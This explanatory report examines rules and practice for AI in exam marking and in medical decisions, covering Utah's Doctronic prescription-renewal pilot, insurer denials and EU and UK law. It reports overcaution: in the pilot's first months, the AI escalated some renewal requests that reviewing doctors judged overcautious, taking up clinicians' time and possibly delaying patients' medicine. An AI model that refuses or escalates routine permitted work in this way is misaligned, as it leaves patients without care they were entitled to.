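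In April 2024 the Texas Tribune reported that the Texas Education Agency expected automated marking to save $15 million to $20 million a year and to cut the number of human scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. Texas has therefore accepted automated marks largely to save money, and uses human checks to limit errors. Some of the tests have high stakes, because high school students must pass them to graduate.

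In 2025, AI used by Massachusetts's testing contractor gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the MCAS state tests. People routinely gave about 10% of the essays a second reading, which should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored ones if the sample was random. Yet the error came to light only after teachers in Lowell read their students' essays and noticed that the preliminary scores looked wrong. The contractor blamed a temporary technical problem and rescored the essays.

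The episode shows the value of letting schools see the essays and scores before the results are final. It doesn't show that AI marks essays badly in general, because a technical fault can disrupt any computer system. The error was less serious for individual students than it would have been a year earlier, because Massachusetts voters ended the use of MCAS as a graduation requirement in 2024.

### Classrooms and universities

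Singapore's Markly is for everyday schoolwork, and a teacher checks its comments before students see them. One English teacher uses its feedback but ignores its suggested grades and decides those himself. A poor comment on a draft does little harm, because he can catch it when he checks or correct it in the next lesson.

Universities mostly set their own rules. The New York Times described two American examples in May 2025. Northeastern University requires people who use AI to say so and to check that the output is accurate and appropriate. Southern New Hampshire University tells its teaching staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT in place of genuine human feedback.

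A student at Southern New Hampshire University found part of her lecturer's exchange with ChatGPT in the comments on her essay, including the marking criteria and a request for feedback that was kind. The lecturer said she had read the essay and used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university allowed. The student could not tell from the comments whether this was true. Students therefore cannot easily rely on a rule against replacing human feedback unless staff must also explain how they used the software, as Northeastern's policy at least partly requires.

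### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its risk. It treats systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, at any level of education and even if the results only guide later teaching. The duties on such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act doesn't ban AI marking or require a person to decide every mark. The supplier will have to manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A school or university that uses it will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Those people must be able to override the system, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. A university that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for marking could take on the supplier's duties as well.

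The Act makes an exception for software that only checks for unusual patterns after a person has finished the assessment. Its example is a program that flags when a teacher seems to have departed from her usual grading. Ofqual encourages similar quality checking, although its rule and the Act differ sharply on whether AI may set the mark.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if the person explicitly consents, if it is necessary for a contract, or if a law that includes safeguards authorises it. A national exam result that determines access to university would very probably count as significant, while a weekly quiz would not.

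An institution can't avoid this right just by having somebody approve the marks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to make a loan. By the same reasoning, an exam mark that a person approves at a glance might count as a fully automated decision.

The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and get a person to intervene. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

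UK data law would allow some automated marking that Ofqual forbids. The law guarantees human review only if a student objects, whereas Ofqual requires a person to judge the work before the student gets a mark. Ofqual's approach protects students who don't know anything has gone wrong or wouldn't think to complain. It is also much more expensive, because examiners have to judge even the work that software would have marked correctly.

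### The A-level grades of 2020

England cancelled its 2020 A-level exams because of the pandemic, so software marked none of them, although people often cite that year's results as a failure of AI marking. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's statistical model then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its current students' earlier attainment. Students received those grades in rank order.

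A strong student could therefore lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly. The model relied more on teachers' estimates in very small classes, which tended to help private schools. It lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades in England. After four days of protest, the government let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

Ofqual said at the time that these weren't solely automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had taken part. Teachers had supplied the rankings but couldn't change a grade that the model got wrong, which shows that people can be involved in a decision without being able to correct it.

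The episode helps to explain why Williamson takes students' expectations so seriously. Students expected experts to judge their own work, but the model graded them without any exam answers, so the episode doesn't show how accurately AI marks scripts. AI marking would at least depend on what each student wrote, though a student might find the result just as hard to challenge.

### How the rules treat different tasks

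The rules depend more on the stakes of an assessment than on how hard it is to mark. Software may comment on a student's draft essay, which is very hard to assess well, but in England AI may not be the sole marker of even a short GCSE answer. New Zealand's writing test is an exception that makes sense mainly because students can retake it.

| Task | Stakes | Openness of the task | Ease of correction | Where the rules put the line |
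|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly quiz | Low | Low: most answers are right or wrong. | Easy: the teacher can change the score. | Software may mark alone from a fixed answer key. |
| Feedback on a draft | Low | High | Easy, if the student or teacher spots the mistake. | Software may draft comments; with Markly, a teacher checks them. |
| Course essay | Moderate, or high if it counts towards a degree | High | Fairly easy until the final results. | Universities set their own rules. In England, a person must decide the mark if the work counts towards a regulated qualification. The EU will treat AI systems for marking essays as high-risk. |
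| National exam | High | Mixed | Hard once a university place has gone; easier if students can soon resit. | England requires human judgement, except where a fixed key settles the mark. New Zealand's writing test and the Texas tests allow AI to mark, with people checking some scripts. |
| Appeal | High | Depends on the answer in dispute | Hard: it may be the student's last chance. | In England, a person must review the marking. EU and UK data law generally lets people ask for human intervention in significant decisions made by software alone. |

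## Rules and practice on AI treatment decisions

Utah has signed an agreement that could eventually let AI renew a patient's prescription for blood pressure tablets before a doctor reviews the request, whereas England does not let AI be the sole marker of even a short GCSE answer. American state and federal laws allow only licensed medical professionals to prescribe, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), so Utah first had to waive some of its own rules. The software has not yet renewed any prescriptions on its own.

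### How the Utah pilot works

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily lift state rules for companies testing AI services. Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors, applied to automate prescription renewals. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

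A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the records conflict, it must pass the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to one. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

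The software may renew prescriptions, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. Renewing a prescription is a decision to leave the treatment as it is, even though it can seem like paperwork. The required checks do not cover whether the patient still thinks the drug is worth taking, though someone who requests more of it presumably does.

The approved list has about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants and contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo says kidney tests are relevant.

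The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals, once a month |

Two news accounts differ from the signed agreement, which is the better guide unless the state has amended it. Becker's reports that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, or about 100 patients' renewals instead of 1,000.

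Passing phase one wouldn't prove much about rare dangers. If doctors found no harmful renewals among 250, the true rate could still be about 12 in every 1,000. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be 2 or 3 in every 1,000. Monthly sampling is even worse at catching an uncommon fault. If the software issued 2,000 renewals in a month and two were dangerous, a 5% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including either. Sampling can show whether the system is getting worse overall, but patients and pharmacists would have to notice most of the rare mistakes.

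### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a doctor, who thought the escalation appropriate in 69% of cases and overcautious in the rest. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

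| What the AI did | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 87 overcautious escalations took up doctors' time and may have delayed some patients' medicine. The 65 prescriptions matter more for safety, because in phase two they would reach the pharmacy before a doctor could ask for anything. They weren't necessarily dangerous, since the doctor might only have wanted a lab result confirmed.

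Fierce Healthcare also reports that a second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and that at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This leaves about 22 doubtful renewals per 1,000 requests instead of 65. But reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate, not lower it. A fairer check would also have given the second doctor a sample of the renewals the first had approved.

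Doctronic's own doctors reviewed a small sample of renewals, judging each on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had fainted twice and the chatbot never got her to mention it, the doctor could have approved the renewal in good faith and been counted as agreeing with the AI. The state has begun an independent review, which would be most useful if the reviewers contacted some patients or read their full medical records.

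About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways to misuse the system, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had put off measuring most outcomes until later phases. The lack of serious incidents is encouraging, but doctors were approving everything, so it doesn't show how the system would perform without them.

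Before the launch, Doctronic had cited its own study of 500 urgent care visits, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. One of its founders told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as Becker's reported. Agreement with doctors can't show that the AI is safer than they are, and urgent care differs from managing a long-term illness.

In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News. But the pilot was still in phase one in August. In October, Origo's Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) said a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

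### The medical board and the missing records

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and they argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill. A patient who keeps refilling a prescription without reassessment may stay on an outdated or second-best treatment for years.

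The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), from the licensing division and the AI policy office, said that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal, so the pilot met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the pilot would enter phase two only after showing consistent safety in phase one. This was a fair answer about how the pilot worked in April, but it didn't address the board's worry about what happens once doctors stop approving each renewal.

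The board also compared the pilot with how a careful doctor handles a refill, while the state, in its May memo, compared it with how refills often happen, with a covering clinician working through a queue and giving each request limited attention. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so without the chatbot some patients may run out of tablets.

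But the memo also accepts the board's best point, that the chatbot can't examine a patient whose records it lacks, as a doctor in an emergency department can, and that old test results and changes over time matter most in long-term illness. The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or give her a free video appointment. It decided that this would shut out too many people, and instead recommended that the company encourage patients to accept one or the other and record the reasons when they decline.

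That compromise is easier to defend for an antihistamine than for a heart drug. The memo therefore proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and requiring blood test results and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The board lost the argument over suspension but helped change the rules, and it now has a joint working group with the AI policy office. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

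John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), has made two objections to these pilots, only the second of which could be resolved by better results. He told Fortune (2026) in January that medicine is about judgement, context and accountability as well as getting the answer. In the autumn he said that AI practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as humans, and that he didn't think it could.

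### Scope creep

Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, has also criticised the pilot. In a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, which TechTarget summarises, she warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. But she thinks most of the drugs on the list are low risk, as Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports, and the State of Utah lists her among its healthcare AI advisers.

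Events so far have matched her prediction well. Utah soon allowed a second company, Legion Health, to use AI to renew some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says the system may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. One company will refill prescriptions for long-term conditions without changing doses, and another will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems.

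The third, Nolla Health, uses AI to choose new prescriptions. A patient scans her face with a phone and enters her medical history, and the software picks from eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Within a year of the Doctronic launch, Utah had moved from letting software continue a drug that a doctor had chosen to letting it choose the drug itself.

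Whether this is the creep Mello feared or sensible progress depends on how the state decides each step. The acne pilot grants broader authority but is less dangerous, since the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Its oversight is also better than Doctronic's, because Nolla met the medical board before approval and a physician chosen by the board will supervise the reviews. Adding riskier drugs to an existing list because nothing had gone wrong with the safer ones would be more worrying. Doctronic hopes to add some of the injectable drugs it left out for safety, including diabetes treatments, but a good record with blood pressure tablets wouldn't be evidence that adding those is safe.

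### From proposing to acting

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a five-level scale that helps show which of Utah's steps matters most. They apply it to a particular task and action, not a whole product, so one system can have different levels for different jobs.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | Lists the patient's current drugs |
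| A1: advisory decision support | Recommends something | Suggests a renewal, which a doctor then writes |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order that a person must authorise | Doctronic in phase one |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no person authorising each case | Doctronic in phases two and three |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages treatment and adapts as it goes | More than Doctronic's agreement allows |

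The examples apply the scale to Utah. Liu and Liu call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary, and the pilot would cross it on entering phase two. Doctors would still review every renewal until phase three, but only after the prescription was issued, so their review can't be the decision to issue it. By the time a doctor spots a problem, the patient may have been taking the tablets for several days.

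A2 requires a person's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves a screenful of renewals with one click would not meet that requirement, even if the company's paperwork still put the system in phase one. Liu and Liu also want a record of what each system may do and under what conditions, with evidence from the place where it will be used, and they would reduce or suspend its authority if those conditions were no longer met. They hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a system, and that not every system should move up the scale. Their paper is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different people would classify the same system in the same way.

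### Who answers for a renewal

Utah's agreement protects patients' right to sue. The state also makes an unusual promise not to discipline clinicians over an AI renewal if they had no contact with the patient and are named only because a prescriber must be listed. This is fair because it keeps clinicians from being blamed for a decision they didn't make. But a patient who reads a doctor's name on the label could easily assume that the doctor had considered her case. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name on the same basis.

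Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But state officials found that the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, and says courts haven't settled the question because hardly anyone has brought such a case.

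On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework setting out how it thinks responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI should be divided among the parties involved (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It builds on earlier AMA guidance for organisations that use such systems. The framework can't bind courts or companies, and the AMA has an interest in limiting its members' liability. But dividing responsibility by what each party did is sensible, and the division changes as the Utah pilot progresses. In phase one, the doctor who approves a renewal can be held responsible for what she could have noticed. In phase two, nobody has judged the case before the drug reaches the patient, so the company that built the system and the state that allowed it bear much more responsibility.

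### When software refuses to pay

Most patients can't pay for an operation themselves if their insurer refuses to cover it. American law has started to treat these refusals separately from treatment choices. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The software must use the patient's own medical history, not only data about groups of patients.

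The law deliberately restricts only refusals, so software may still approve a request without a person. This makes sense if the main danger is that patients go without care they need. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money and may lead to an unnecessary procedure, though one the doctor and patient agreed on, whereas a mistaken refusal affects someone who is already ill and may not have the energy to appeal.

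Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help review requests for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The programme's rules require a licensed clinician to make any decision that a service doesn't meet Medicare's requirements. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal.

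In August 2026 BBC Science Focus reported on a patient who was told that AI had refused his treatment. If the WISeR rules applied to him, a clinician should have made that decision, so either he was misinformed or the clinician's part was too small for anyone to mention. The rules alone don't prevent the second. A reviewer who received 40 proposed refusals an hour would have 90 seconds for each, barely enough to read a summary. The companies also earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they have a reason to refuse more and review refusals quickly.

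Medicare could test whether its clinicians make the decisions themselves by publishing how often they overturn a proposed refusal, how long they spend on each, and how many refusals are reversed on appeal. It could also add some deliberately wrong refusals to the cases they review and count how many they catch, much as exam boards use pre-marked answers, called seeds, to check markers.

### Therapy, prescribing and patients' rights

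Illinois took the opposite approach to Utah. In August 2025 it banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with some conditions, to prepare notes. They may not let it have therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

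Weizenbaum would have approved of Illinois's ban on AI therapy, but concern about unsafe advice to distressed people is enough to justify it. Illinois ought to reconsider a ban based on that concern if trials show that a particular system is safe and helps people who can't get a therapist. For now, the ban covers even adults who understand the choice and would prefer an AI system.

In contrast to Illinois's ban, a federal bill would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill, the Healthy Technology Act, in January 2025. It would settle whether an AI prescriber needs FDA permission as well as a state's, which remains unclear in Utah. States license doctors and the FDA regulates medical devices, but an AI prescriber has features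 of both. The FDA told Politico that the Doctronic pilot was outside its authority, while some experts quoted by ABC News think the system falls within it. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions generally counts as a medical device, and the rules get stricter as the possible harm increases. The strictest class covers software whose advice could lead to death or irreversible damage. An outside body must assess most of these products before sale. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, also treats medical software that needs such an assessment as high-risk, though the EU has postponed the duties that follow. Neither set of rules authorises software to practise medicine, because each country decides who may prescribe. Data protection law is also stricter for health than for exams. A fully automated decision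 that uses health data and significantly affects a patient requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Ploug and his colleagues argued that regulating products by risk leaves patients with too little control. They propose rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data. These rights would protect patients in ways that product rules can't, because a patient may not want a device involved in her care even if it is safe on average.

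A second opinion would have to come from a doctor, or at least an independent system, since the same model would probably repeat its mistake. Utah's pilot already lets patients ask for a human review, which is close to what Ploug and his colleagues want, but a district with no doctors would have to pay for a reviewer elsewhere to offer the same right. An explanation costs less to provide than a second opinion, but it is easier to fake.

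### Where the line falls, decision by decision

The rules give software the most freedom where a person has already chosen the treatment or where a mistake is likely to be mild. They are only loosely related to how soon a decision's effects appear. The effect of an insulin pump's adjustment shows within minutes, whereas the harm from renewing an unsuitable drug might take months to appear. Yet Utah's pilots allow software to renew a prescription and forbid it to change the dose. That is defensible if the aim is to preserve a clinician's earlier judgement, but software can then renew a mistaken prescription as easily as a good one.

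| Decision | Reversibility | Dependence on values | Speed of feedback | Where the rules put the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Usually high: the patient can stop the drug. | Low to moderate: she may no longer want it. | Weeks to years | Utah lets AI propose renewals of listed drugs for a doctor to approve. Its agreement would later let AI issue them first. |
| Dose adjustment | Often high, but one bad dose can do lasting harm. | Low with an agreed target, higher when side effects matter. | Minutes for insulin, weeks for many tablets | Utah's renewal pilots forbid it. Automated insulin pumps do it within set limits. |
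| New drug | Varies: high for an acne cream, lower for drugs with lasting effects. | Moderate to high | Days to months | Normally a licensed prescriber decides. Utah is testing AI prescriptions for eight acne treatments. |
| Surgery | Low, and none when a surgeon removes an organ. | High | Days for complications, years for some benefits | A clinician recommends it and the patient must consent. None of Utah's pilots covers it. |
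| Withdrawal of care | None if the patient dies. | Very high | Often too late to correct a mistake | The patient or her surrogate decides with clinicians. None of Utah's pilots covers it. |
| Denial of cover | High on paper, but delay can do permanent harm. | Moderate: "medically necessary" leaves room for judgement. | Slow, and absent if nobody appeals | California and WISeR require a qualified person to make the refusal. California lets software approve alone. |
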